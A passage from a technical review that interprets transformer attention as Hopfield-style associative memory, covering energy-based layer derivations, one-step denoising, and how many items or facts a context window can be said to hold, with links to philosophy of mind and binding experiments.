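A Hopfield network can repeat its update because its output is a vector of the same kind as its input. An attention head's output is an average of values, and it need not work as a query. Suppose the keys are again $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, with $\beta = 8$, and each value is its key turned by 90 degrees. These values are linear functions of the keys, so the proof covers them. The query $(0.8, 0.2)$ selects the first key, and the output is close to $(0,1)$. If we feed this back as a query, it selects the second key, and the output is almost exactly the third key. The next output is near $(0,-1)$, where there is no key, and the energy jumps from 0.14 to 1.05. The state doesn't settle, even though the attention weights are correct at every step.

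Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, worked out which matrices have to match for attention to descend an energy. Their energy for the token at position $i$, with the tokens up to $i$ held fixed, is

$$E_i(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{\text{heads}} \ln \sum_{j \leq i} e^{\beta\, k_j \cdot q(x)}, \qquad q(x) = W_Q^{\mathsf T}x .$$

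One gradient step of size 1 from the token's current vector $x_i$ gives

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_Q \sum_{j \leq i} w_{ij}\, k_j .$$

This is ordinary attention restricted so that the values equal the keys and the query matrix also maps each head's output back to the token vectors. The same matrices then determine both which tokens match and what passes between them.

A gradient step can still implement copying, even though it pulls the query towards keys the query already resembles and a copying head must supply something the query lacks. If half of a key's components describe what to match and the other half hold the content to pass on, a query with a blank second half retrieves the content by ordinary pattern completion. This leaves fewer dimensions for matching.

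Xu and colleagues trained language models with tied weights and hundreds of millions of parameters. They report that these models can match comparable ones built like Meta's Llama. At least at that scale, a free value matrix does not seem essential for good performance.

### When one update is the best answer

A Hopfield network normally runs until its state settles, but an attention head makes only one update. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) describes a task for which a single update is correct. The context holds clean samples from an unknown distribution, and the query is another sample from it with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to each component. The model must estimate the original sample with the lowest possible mean squared error.

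The best estimate is the average of all possible clean vectors $x$, weighted by their probability given the noisy query $q$. The noise contributes a factor of $e^{-\|x-q\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ to each weight. If all clean vectors have the same length, only the overlap in this exponent varies with $x$, and the factor becomes proportional to $e^{x \cdot q/\sigma^2}$. Averaging over the $N$ context samples $x_\mu$ in place of the unknown distribution gives

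$$q' = \frac{\sum_\mu x_\mu\, e^{x_\mu \cdot q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_\mu e^{x_\mu \cdot q/\sigma^2}},$$

which is one update of the softmax network with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. Smart and colleagues prove that it converges to the best estimate as the number of samples grows.

Suppose the state is one-dimensional and the clean values are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers. If the updates continue, each one changes the current state $s$ to $\tanh(s/\sigma^2)$.

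| Noise variance | Query | After one update | After many updates | Expected squared error, one update | Expected squared error, many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In the first row, further updates erase the information in the query, because every query ends at 0. In the second row, the query implies a 77 per cent chance that the clean value was $+1$, and further updates raise this to near certainty.

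Smart and colleagues show the first effect with 20 samples on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the covariance condition for fixed points implies that each update brings any two queries at least ten times closer together. The first update leaves a small difference between them, and the noise is too high to justify keeping more. Later updates remove that difference. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) describes a network that always contracts in this way as a memory collapsed to a single spurious attractor.

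Training can find the one-step solution. Smart and colleagues trained single attention layers from random weights with 500 context samples in 16 dimensions. The layers came close to the lowest possible error, and their weight matrices approached multiples of the identity matrix, as the theory predicts. The match was looser for clustered samples, where the learned $\beta$ was 5.1, while the formula for very narrow clusters gives 10.

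*Attention over noisy examples* (2026) reaches a related result for a memory that stores several noisy examples of each underlying pattern. A small $\beta$ mixes different patterns, a large one reproduces single examples, and values in between recover the underlying pattern. This middle range runs from $1/d$ to $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to constants, and is wider for one update than for repeated updates. The paper calls this consistent with how transformers use attention but does not claim it as an explanation.

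In both cases the best output is an average, which may not equal any stored vector. Neither result shows that heads in language models perform this estimation, and an average would be wrong for a head that has to copy one token exactly.

### Keys that move, and the Energy Transformer

A Hopfield network's stored patterns stay fixed while its state changes. In self-attention, every token supplies both a query and a key, so a layer that updates the tokens also changes the stored patterns, and the next layer applies its own matrices. For a single text, BERT's 144 heads have 144 different sets of stored patterns, and lowering the energy for one set doesn't necessarily lower it for the others. Repeating one layer with the same matrices doesn't guarantee that the energy falls either, because when a token moves towards the keys it matches, its own key also changes, which can raise the energy of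 the tokens that attend to it.

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, started from one energy for all tokens and derived the layer from it. Let $g_A$ be the normalized vector of token $A$, with query $q_A$ and key $k_A$. The attention part of the energy, for one head, is

$$E_{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{A} \ln \sum_{B \neq A} e^{\beta\, k_B \cdot q_A} .$$

If $p_{AB}$ is the weight that query $A$ gives to key $B$, this energy pushes token $A$ in the direction

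$$-\frac{\partial E_{\text{att}}}{\partial g_A} = \sum_{B \neq A} p_{AB}\, W_Q k_B + \sum_{B \neq A} p_{BA}\, W_K q_B .$$

The first sum is attention with the same tied weights as in Xu and colleagues' model. The second sum, which has no counterpart in a transformer, moves the key of token $A$ towards the queries of the tokens that attend to $A$. Without it, the shared energy could rise.

The rest of the block had to change as well. A feed-forward layer normally passes each token separately through a set of hidden units. The Energy Transformer replaces this layer with a Hopfield network that has learned, constant patterns, and adds the network's energy to that of attention.

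| | Ordinary transformer | Energy Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Have their own matrix | Follow from the key and query matrices |
| Information flow in attention | From the attended token to the attending one | In both directions |
| Feed-forward weights | Separate for input and output | The same for input and output |
| Order | Attention first, then feed-forward | Both at the same time |
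| Layer normalization | Rescales vectors between operations | Acts as the neurons' activation function |
| Depth | Different layers, each used once | One block, repeated |

The tokens follow $\tau\, dx_A/dt = -\partial E/\partial g_A$, where $x_A$ is the vector before normalization. The energy therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_A \Big(\frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A}\Big)^{\!\mathsf T} M_A\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A}, \qquad M_A = \frac{\partial g_A}{\partial x_A} .$$

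Layer normalization is the gradient of a convex function, so $M_A$ has no negative eigenvalues and the energy can't rise. This guarantee applies to continuous time, but the working model takes finite steps. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) leaves layer normalization out of a hardware version and still obtains an energy with the same attention and Hopfield parts.

Hoover and colleagues first trained the model to fill in photographs with half of their patches hidden, applying the same block for 12 steps. It reproduced textures and outlines well but sometimes failed on larger structures, such as the second eye of a dog. Nearly all the useful signal to the hidden patches came from attention in the early steps, and later from the Hopfield part, which sharpened the patches.

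The numerical results are for graphs. In detecting anomalous nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, the model beat a conventional graph transformer in all 16 comparisons, by 0.7 to 15.3 points. It also beat the best earlier methods on seven of eight data sets for classifying whole graphs. For that task, Hoover and colleagues stacked several blocks, so the single-energy argument applies within each block but not to the whole model. These results show that the energy constraint is compatible with good performance, but they don't isolate its effect, because the compared models differ in other ways too. Hoover and colleagues left language for future work.

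### Masks and positions

A shared energy poses a problem for models that generate text, because they use a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. The second sum in the Energy Transformer's update runs over the tokens that attend to $A$, and under a causal mask these all come after $A$. Descending the shared energy would therefore pass information from later tokens to earlier positions, revealing the words the model is supposed to predict.

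Xu and colleagues avoid this by giving each position its own energy and holding the earlier tokens fixed. This works with causal language models, but there is no longer a single energy that decreases for the whole text. With a causal mask, the number $N$ of stored patterns in the capacity formulas also equals the query token's position, so the tenth token has ten stored patterns.

Position codes change the stored patterns. Rotary embeddings, a common method, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the distance between them. For a given query, each stored pattern is a key rotated according to its distance from that query. Two identical tokens at different distances therefore act as different patterns, and the rotations change for the next query. Xu and colleagues found that this complicates the derivation, because the tied matrices would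 have to depend on both positions. They instead used a method that subtracts a distance penalty from each score. The penalty goes into the exponent of the energy, and the gradient is still a softmax average of the keys.

### Residual connections and normalization

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. One Hopfield update replaces the state $s$ with $Xp$, the weighted average of the patterns, whereas an attention layer with a residual connection gives $s + Xp$. Even with tied weights, these are different updates. Since

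$$s + Xp = 2\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}Xp\Big),$$

the residual version amounts to a gradient step of half the usual size on the softmax energy, followed by a doubling of the state's length. The doubling matters because a longer query has the same effect on the weights as a larger $\beta$. Normalizing the vector before the next comparison removes the extra length.

Normalization matters even more for Xu and colleagues' energy, which has no quadratic term. Otherwise, the energy could fall without limit as the state vector's norm grew.

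They also derive a gated feed-forward layer, the type common in current language models, as a gradient step. Its input and output weights must again match, and a third set of weights computes a gate from the token's starting vector. The gate stays fixed during the step, so the energy function depends partly on the starting vector, whereas an ordinary Hopfield network has the same energy function for every starting state.

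### A hidden state carried between layers

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, used the Hopfield connection to change attention. The two-layer network of 2020 yields attention if its hidden units react instantly, which physicists call the adiabatic limit. Masumura and Taki let them react with a delay. In discrete steps, with one step for each transformer layer $\ell$, this gives

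$$x_{\ell+1} = a\,x_\ell + (1-a)\sum_\mu \mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell)_\mu\, v_\mu, \qquad h_\ell = a' h_{\ell-1} + (1-a')\,K_\ell\, q_\ell .$$

The first equation contains a weighted residual connection. In the second, $h_\ell$ is a running average of the attention scores from this layer and earlier ones. With $a' = 0.5$, the current layer's scores have a weight of one half, the previous layer's have a weight of one quarter, and so on. Setting both $a$ and $a'$ to zero gives ordinary attention without a residual connection.

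The change adds no trainable parameters. Masumura and Taki trained models with and without it and compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

| Model and training text | Ordinary attention | With hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, WikiText-103 | 22.87 | 20.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium, WikiText-103 | 20.85 | 19.61 |
| Small LLaMA, WikiText-103 | 14.49 | 14.29 |
| Small LLaMA, DailyMail | 19.36 | 18.97 |
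| Small LLaMA, BookCorpus | 23.76 | 23.50 |

The improvement is 6 to 9 per cent for GPT-2, which dates from 2019, but only 1 to 2 per cent for the more recent LLaMA design. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, accuracy rose from 76.1 to as much as 77.1 per cent. Results on smaller image sets were mixed. In Masumura and Taki's own figures for transfer to four new image tasks, one result fell from 95.0 to 83.6 per cent, although they describe transfer as consistently good.

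They attribute the gains to a reduction in over-smoothing, which they call rank collapse. In an ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the distribution of cosine similarities between tokens peaked close to 1, and adding the hidden state removed this peak. A CIFAR-10 experiment without residual connections gave results consistent with this explanation. Ordinary attention got worse beyond two layers, while the modified version improved up to four. At eight layers, the modified version still reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary attention. At twelve layers, both performed at chance.

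These gains support the memory interpretation only indirectly. Masumura and Taki note that they don't tie the two sets of weights, which removes the guarantee that the energy falls. Their running average also combines scores from layers with different keys and matrices, whereas a hidden unit in the original network refers to the same pattern throughout recall. Masumura and Taki also mention earlier work that reused attention scores across layers for purely practical reasons. The Hopfield derivation suggested a useful modification, but that modification can work whether or not the network is recalling patterns.

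*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) instead lets the attention weights themselves change over time. For one query with scores $z_\mu$, it assigns the weights $w_\mu$ a free energy,

$$-\sum_\mu w_\mu z_\mu + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_\mu w_\mu \ln w_\mu .$$

The first term of the free energy is lowest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring keys, and the second is lowest when the weights are even. The softmax weights minimize their sum, which then equals $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_\mu e^{\beta z_\mu}$, the form of the Energy Transformer's attention energy. Ordinary attention therefore corresponds to weights already at equilibrium.

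### What kind of claim the equivalence is

Recent papers differ widely in how strong an equivalence they claim. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) calls the softmax energy equivalent to transformer attention and treats each head as performing one step of gradient descent on it. For a head with free values, this description holds for the attention weights but not for the output.

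Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network models, likewise state that one Hopfield update is exactly one attention layer. Yet they describe the relations between attention, Hopfield retrieval and a family of recurrent models as "not identity but a set of formal bridges". They also rate how closely each model resembles the brain, and class Hopfield retrieval as a "functional analogy" to associative memory. They rate attention lower, as "none or historical inspiration", because it uses the same formula but "discards the energy landscape" that Hopfield retrieval descends.

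Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, object that the Hopfield energies contain the exponential and the normalization "by design". How far this objection holds depends partly on the history of each term. Demircigil and colleagues chose the exponential for its storage capacity, but Ramsauer and colleagues added the logarithm, which produces the normalization, when the attention formula was already well known. Dehghani recommends reading the papers in order, so that the softmax relation appears as "a derived continuation of an energy program rather than a retrospective slogan", a description that fits the exponential better than the logarithm.

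A gradient determines its energy up to a constant, so any energy whose gradient contains the softmax average must contain the log-sum-exp term. The matching formula alone is therefore weak evidence that attention works as a memory. Better evidence would be a successful prediction about trained models that the attention formula doesn't already imply. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) also points out that the Hopfield interpretation needs the softmax, so it does not extend to attention with simple thresholds.

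Arola-Fernández and colleagues also object that these energies describe what a head reads, but not when it appeared in the text or whether the head should read anything. Softmax weights always add up to one, even if no key is relevant. For the same reason, a softmax head without a sink cannot count how often a word occurs. Five copies of a word among 50 tokens get the same total weight as ten copies among 100.

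One proposed model treats each token as an oscillator whose frequency depends on the token's age. A receiver, also an oscillator, synchronizes with tokens that match the query and have a suitable age. The receiver's squared weights add up to one above a certain coupling strength and to less than one below it. Small networks built this way learned to give no answer when the requested item was missing and to count up to 15 copies. In a small language model, the mechanism nearly matched softmax at the training length and kept its accuracy on much longer texts. Whether this holds in large models is unknown.

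But their model also includes design choices. It selects tokens by a power of their overlap with the query and fixes the length of the receiver's state at one. It derives the threshold and how the weights depend on age. Attention sinks already let softmax transformers ignore irrelevant context, so the objection applies more to the Hopfield account than to what transformers can do.

At the other extreme, Wang (2026), in *You could have invented transformers from memory*, summarizes the memory interpretation as "Every layer is a memory store". Feed-forward layers fit this description better than attention layers in one respect, because their weights are the same for every text. Hoover and colleagues reserve the word "memories" for such constant patterns and call the keys in their own model dynamical variables. But the keys of an attention head are also constant during a single update, so in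 that sense an attention layer is also a store, which the model refills for each text and replaces at the next layer.

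## 2023 to 2026: whether the contents of a context window can be counted

A softmax head keeps one entry for every token in view, so its contents look easy to count: a context window of 100,000 tokens would hold 100,000 memories. That is the right number of entries, but the capacity theorems, the experiments and the philosophical debate about neural networks count other things. At least five quantities could serve as a measure of what a head holds:

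- entries, the pairs of keys and values in the head
- fixed points of the head's energy
- items that some query retrieves with at least a chosen share of the attention weight
- bits of information about the text that a reader could recover from the head's outputs
- contents as philosophers of mind use the word, such as the separate facts in a text

### Two patterns, five counts

Suppose a head stores the one-dimensional patterns +1 and −1. For a state $s$, their softmax weights are proportional to $e^{\beta s}$ and $e^{-\beta s}$. The new state is the first weight minus the second:

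$$s' = \frac{e^{\beta s} - e^{-\beta s}}{e^{\beta s} + e^{-\beta s}} = \tanh(\beta s) .$$

The state 0 is always a fixed point. The curve $\tanh(\beta s)$ leaves the origin with slope $\beta$ and then flattens. Up to $\beta = 1$, it meets the line $s' = s$ only at the origin. Above $\beta = 1$, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once more on each side of the origin. These two crossings are stable fixed points, and the fixed point at 0 becomes unstable.

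| $\beta$ | Entries | Stable fixed points | Weight on a pattern when the query equals it | Patterns above a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | one, at 0 | 73% | 0 |
| 1.05 | 2 | two, at ±0.37 | 89% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2 | two, at ±0.66 | 92% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | two, at ±0.96 | 98% | 2 |

The entries are the same in every row. The number of patterns that pass the 90 per cent threshold rises from zero to two at $\beta = 1.10$, slightly later than the number of stable fixed points does. With a threshold of one half, both patterns pass at every $\beta$.

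Both patterns count as stored under Ramsauer and colleagues' definition once $\beta$ exceeds 1, because every positive state then converges to one fixed point and every negative state to the other. At $\beta = 1.05$, however, the network settles 0.63 away from the stored pattern.

Suppose each of the two entries is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the pair holds 2 bits. A head without position codes gives the same output for (+1, −1) as for (−1, +1), so a reader can recover at most 1.5 bits. A single query at 0 recovers all 1.5 bits at any $\beta$, because its output is the unweighted average of the patterns, which is 1, 0 or −1. Changing $\beta$ can therefore change the number of fixed points without changing how much information is recoverable.

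The formula can't determine the number of contents, because the two patterns might record two facts or the two possible answers to one question.

Fixed points can also outnumber entries. Schimmenti and Ciarchi studied 80 patterns in 8 groups of 10. At $\beta = 60$, the 80 single-pattern states and the 8 group averages are all stable, so there are at least 88 fixed points. The gap is much larger in the classical network. Ramsauer and colleagues cite several proofs that its number of energy minima grows exponentially with $d$, although its capacity grows no faster than $d$.

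### The counts for a realistic head

For a head with 64 dimensions, $\beta = 1/8$ and random keys of length 8, the earlier estimates give these typical counts:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Keys with a fixed point nearby | about 100 | few or none | few or none |
| Keys that can get 90% of the weight | about 100 | few or none | few or none |
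| Keys that can get half the weight | about 100 | about 1,000 | few or none |
| Upper limit on bits about the text | 1,300 | 13,000 | 130,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, either 1,000 or zero is a defensible count of the patterns the head can retrieve, depending on the threshold. No theorem determines the right threshold, which depends on how much of the correct value the rest of the model needs. For example, BlockSearch could answer some questions when the correct document typically had about 2 per cent of the weight.

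The last row assumes a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each token carries at most 13 bits. The model computes its keys and values from the text, so they can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. But at 16 bits per number, one key and one value of this size take up 2,048 bits of memory, about 160 times the token's 13.

Krotov and Hopfield estimate how many memories a network can hold by dividing its capacity in bits by the size of one memory. A network with $d^2$ connections of a few bits each (they cite measurements of 2.7 to 4.7 bits for real synapses) has room for about $d$ memories of $d$ bits. The division is valid because they assume the memories are unrelated. Facts in a text are usually related, so dividing the text's information by the size of a typical fact would not give the number of facts.

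### Beliefs that act one at a time

Philosophers faced a similar problem around 1990 with much smaller networks. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) begins with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs and memories. They treat a belief as a state with a meaning, which a person can gain or lose on its own and which can cause behavior on its own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call these assumptions propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

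Their example of separate causes involves Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the ordinary view, there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other, or both.

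Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which such questions seem to have no answer. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", as true or false. A second network learned the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout their weights, and no part of the second one corresponded to the added sentence. Every answer used many weights, and every weight affected many answers. They concluded that if human memory works in this way, nothing in it matches what people call a belief. (They did not argue that it does.)

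Even the number of sentences stored in the first network is uncertain, since one could say 16, 21, or none. Three animals and seven attributes make 21 possible sentences. The network was trained on 16 of them but gives an answer for each of the 21. Ramsey and colleagues report its answers for two of the five it never saw, that cats have legs and that they don't have scales, and both are correct.

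A softmax head comes closer to propositional modularity than this network does. An engineer can delete one key and its value without changing the head's other entries. If the deleted entry had weight $w$, the remaining weights all grow by the factor $1/(1-w)$, so their proportions stay the same.

The entries also avoid an objection that Ramsey and colleagues made to identifying beliefs with patterns of activity. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a pattern of activity in Ramsey's network disappears as soon as the input changes. Keys and values are also patterns of activity, but a transformer normally keeps them for as long as the text is in the context window, whether or not a query uses them.

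Separate causal activity is harder to establish. Softmax gives every entry a positive weight, so every entry contributes something to every output. If an entry about the hotel gets 60 per cent of the weight and one about the train gets 30, both of Clouseau's beliefs are partly active, and classing either as simply active or inactive requires choosing a threshold. Sparse weights would make some entries inactive. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since attention sinks get most of the weight in some heads and contribute almost nothing.

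Deleting an entry and checking whether the model's answer changes is a more direct test, but it can miss causes. If either of Clouseau's beliefs is enough for the conclusion, deleting one changes nothing, even if both were in use. A specific loss is not conclusive evidence either. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, an online textbook chapter, describes 1994 work by Farah in which damaging one part of a network with distributed storage impaired one ability and spared others. It also reports a later objection that such networks can develop local storage during training, and that damaging their more local hidden units caused the more specific losses.

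### Contents that share resources

Tim van Gelder proposed a criterion based on storage instead of causes. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defines distribution as superposition, in which a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents. In a 1991 version that LibreTexts quotes, two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. Superposition then comes in degrees and depends on what counts as a resource.

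For a softmax head, the result depends on what counts as a resource. If the resources are entries, each token has its own. If they are the learned matrices that produce the keys and values, all tokens share them. If they are the components of a single value vector, everything that vector represents may be superposed in it.

By the same definition, some classical models are also superposed. In a semantic network, which represents facts as labeled links between concepts, "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" share the node for fur. LibreTexts raises this as an objection to using superposition to distinguish neural networks from classical models. Ramsey and colleagues, however, use a semantic network as their example of modular storage, because one can remove a single fact from it. Contents can therefore be distinct even if they share some resources.

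Linear attention shows that even complete sharing can be. Suppose it stores the value 1 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the value −1 under the key $(0.8, -0.6)$. Adding the two products gives

$$W = 1\cdot(0.6,\ 0.8) - 1\cdot(0.8,\ -0.6) = (-0.2,\ 1.4) .$$

The two pairs are superposed in $W$. Both of its numbers depend on both pairs, and setting either number to zero damages both memories. The pairs still act separately because their keys are at right angles, so a query equal to the first key returns exactly 1 whatever the second pair's value.

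Forster and Saidel used a different model to make this objection to Ramsey and colleagues in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994). They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that contents stored in the same units and connections must all be active together. One could reply that contents which act separately are not truly distributed. In the example, each pair has its own direction but not its own weight. This reply keeps the link between the two criteria, but it makes superposition depend on whether one describes the store by its weights or by its directions.

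*Superpositional connectionism*, a reply to the critic Marinov, suggests looking at what happens when a network learns something new, because the effects of superposed storage are most visible then. When a new token arrives, linear attention changes its whole matrix, whereas softmax attention adds an entry and leaves the old ones unchanged. Retrieval suffers in both cases, but in softmax attention it suffers because the new entry competes with the old ones for attention weight, so removing the new entry restores the old output exactly.

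Failing to find separate parts in a model would not prove that it has no separate contents. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan argues that connectionism could fail to support the everyday theory of beliefs without showing that theory to be false. If so, one could count the facts a transformer has picked up from a text by the questions it can answer, without assigning each fact to a part of the model.

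### From entries to facts

The sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" states four facts in twelve words. With one token per word (and ignoring punctuation), a model with 12 layers of 12 heads makes 1,728 entries from it. Each word, including "ale", has 144 different keys rather than a single one.

In the first layer, an entry depends only on its own token and perhaps its position. After that layer, each token's vector also contains information that attention brought from other tokens. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) cites earlier studies reporting that models collect the information about a whole group, such as Ann and ale, at its last member. The last member is the natural place because the causal mask prevents the vector for "Ann" from containing information about a drink that comes later. An entry for "ale" in a later layer may therefore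 hold the whole fact, while those for "Ann" and "loves" hold parts of it.

As a result, removing an entry may not remove the fact it holds. If an engineer deletes the entries for "ale" in every head and layer after the model has read the text, later tokens may still contain information copied from them. Deleting the word and running the model again removes that information, but also changes the entries of the tokens that follow. The test of losing one belief at a time therefore works for the entries of a single head, but less neatly for the facts in the text.

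A single vector can also represent many things. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) studies vectors that superpose large sets of symbols. Each symbol can be retrieved until crosstalk becomes too strong. As a rough example, suppose each of 8,192 symbols has a random vector of 4,096 signs, and the vectors of 50 symbols are added up. A symbol in the sum has an overlap of about 4,096 with it, and any other symbol has an overlap of about 0. Both overlaps have a standard deviation of about 450, so a threshold halfway between them identifies all 50 symbols correctly with a probability of about 98 per cent. One token's vector could in principle represent 50 items in this way, although a head with 64 dimensions would read only a small part of it at a time.

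Conversely, one fact can require several tokens. In the needle tests by Wu and colleagues, a model with some retrieval heads disabled could mention the sandwich from the hidden sentence but omit the park. Since the model could retrieve only part of the sentence, the sentence was not an indivisible item in memory.

Some of the contents of a context window are implied rather than stated. If a text ranks 20 people by height using 19 comparisons, each between neighbors in the ranking, it determines the order of all 190 pairs. A model that answers correctly about every pair could have stored the 19 comparisons and reasoned from them, or stored one ordered list. Its answers alone would not show which it did, and neither would the number of tokens.

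### Associative recall

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by fixing in advance what counts as an item. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, defined a task called multi-query associative recall. The input lists pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2 and then repeats the letters in another order, such as A, C, F, E, B. At each repeated letter, the model must produce the number paired with it, so the correct answers here are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. Earlier associative recall tasks required recalling only one item per input and used small vocabularies.

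A two-layer transformer can solve this by first passing information about each token to the next one, so that the key for the 4 encodes A. When A appears again, its query in the second layer matches that key and retrieves the 4. Each pair then has its own entry, which is the closest a text can come to having one entry per fact.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on inputs of 64 to 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention with a model dimension of 64 solved the task perfectly at every length. Gated convolutions, an alternative that needs less compute and combines tokens through filters that don't depend on the text, exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only if their dimension was at least as large as the number of tokens.

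The experiment counts retrieved items, which gives only a lower bound for attention. An input of 512 tokens holds at most 256 pairs, while a 64-dimensional head can give half its weight to the correct key among 1,800 random ones. The experiment also can't show how much weight the correct entry received, because a model can answer correctly whenever that entry's value stands out enough.

An accompanying proof that attention can solve the task provides little information about softmax capacity. It gives every word in the vocabulary its own component, so different keys don't overlap and the construction works even without the softmax. With 8,192 words, the vectors in the proof have 24,576 components, compared with 64 in the experiment.

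Arora and colleagues also looked for recall in ordinary text. They selected tokens that completed a two-token sequence which had appeared earlier in the same text, but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. These made up 6.4 per cent of tokens and accounted for 82 per cent of the average difference in prediction quality between attention and the gated convolutions. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

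Converting the models' perplexities into bits gives a partial measure of recoverable information. On the repeated pairs, a model with attention had a perplexity of 2.16, or 1.1 bits of uncertainty per token. Hyena, a gated convolution of similar size, had 5.00, or 2.3 bits, though it was slightly better on all other tokens. The attention model therefore extracted about 1.2 bits more from the text for each repeated pair, but this difference doesn't measure the total that either model could recover.

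### Recall from large collections

Later tests use real documents but keep the basic design of storing many items and asking for one. The BlockSearch accuracies that Gollapudi and colleagues reported are a count of retrieved items, and they too have an equivalent in bits. Naming the right document among $N$ equally likely ones conveys $\log_2 N$ bits. If the model is right with probability $a$, its answer conveys at least

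$$\log_2 N - H_2(a) - (1-a)\log_2(N-1)$$

bits on average, where $H_2(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. The minimum applies when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong documents.

| Documents | Correct answers | Bits conveyed, at least | Bits if always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 1.6 | 12.3 |
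| 10,000 | 0.2% | less than 0.01 | 13.3 |

The near-zero result at 10,000 documents does not mean that the entries had lost the information. The version with Scalable-Softmax and routing conveyed at least about 2 bits per question from a collection of that size, but it was trained separately, so its entries may not contain the same information.

### How models bind entities to attributes

To answer a question about the color of the square in a text about a green square and a blue circle, a model must connect "square" with "green" and not with "blue". Researchers call this binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute. Here, "green" and "square" would share one ID, and "blue" and "circle" another. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model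 of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

The IDs form a continuous space rather than a fixed set of labels, and the distance between two IDs reflects how well the model can tell them apart. The number of bindings a model can keep distinct therefore depends on the geometry of this space, much as the capacity of a memory depends on the separation of its patterns. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a related set of directions that encode the order in which entities and attributes appear and are crucial to binding.

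Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how models choose among 20 groups of entities. They covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of these models on all ten of their tasks. Their method copies the vector at the last token from a run on one text into a run on another. Suppose the model is reading the sentence about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim, followed by a question about what Tim loves. The copied vector comes from a text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, with a question about what Ann loves. The new answer reveals what the copied vector referred to:

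| New answer | What the vector referred to | Name of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| jam | The second group in the text | positional |
| ale | Whatever belongs with Ann | lexical |
| pie | The word "pie" itself | reflexive |

In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, position alone determined the answer for the first and last groups, but explained only about 20 per cent of answers for the middle groups. There, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mainly the lexical one if the requested entity came last in its group and the reflexive one if it came first.

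Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the copied vector contained a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which did not appear in the first text. When they copied the vector just before the layer where retrieval begins, the model did not answer "cod", but when they copied it one layer later, the model did. The earlier vector evidently contained a pointer that works only if the text has a matching entry, and the later one contained the word itself.

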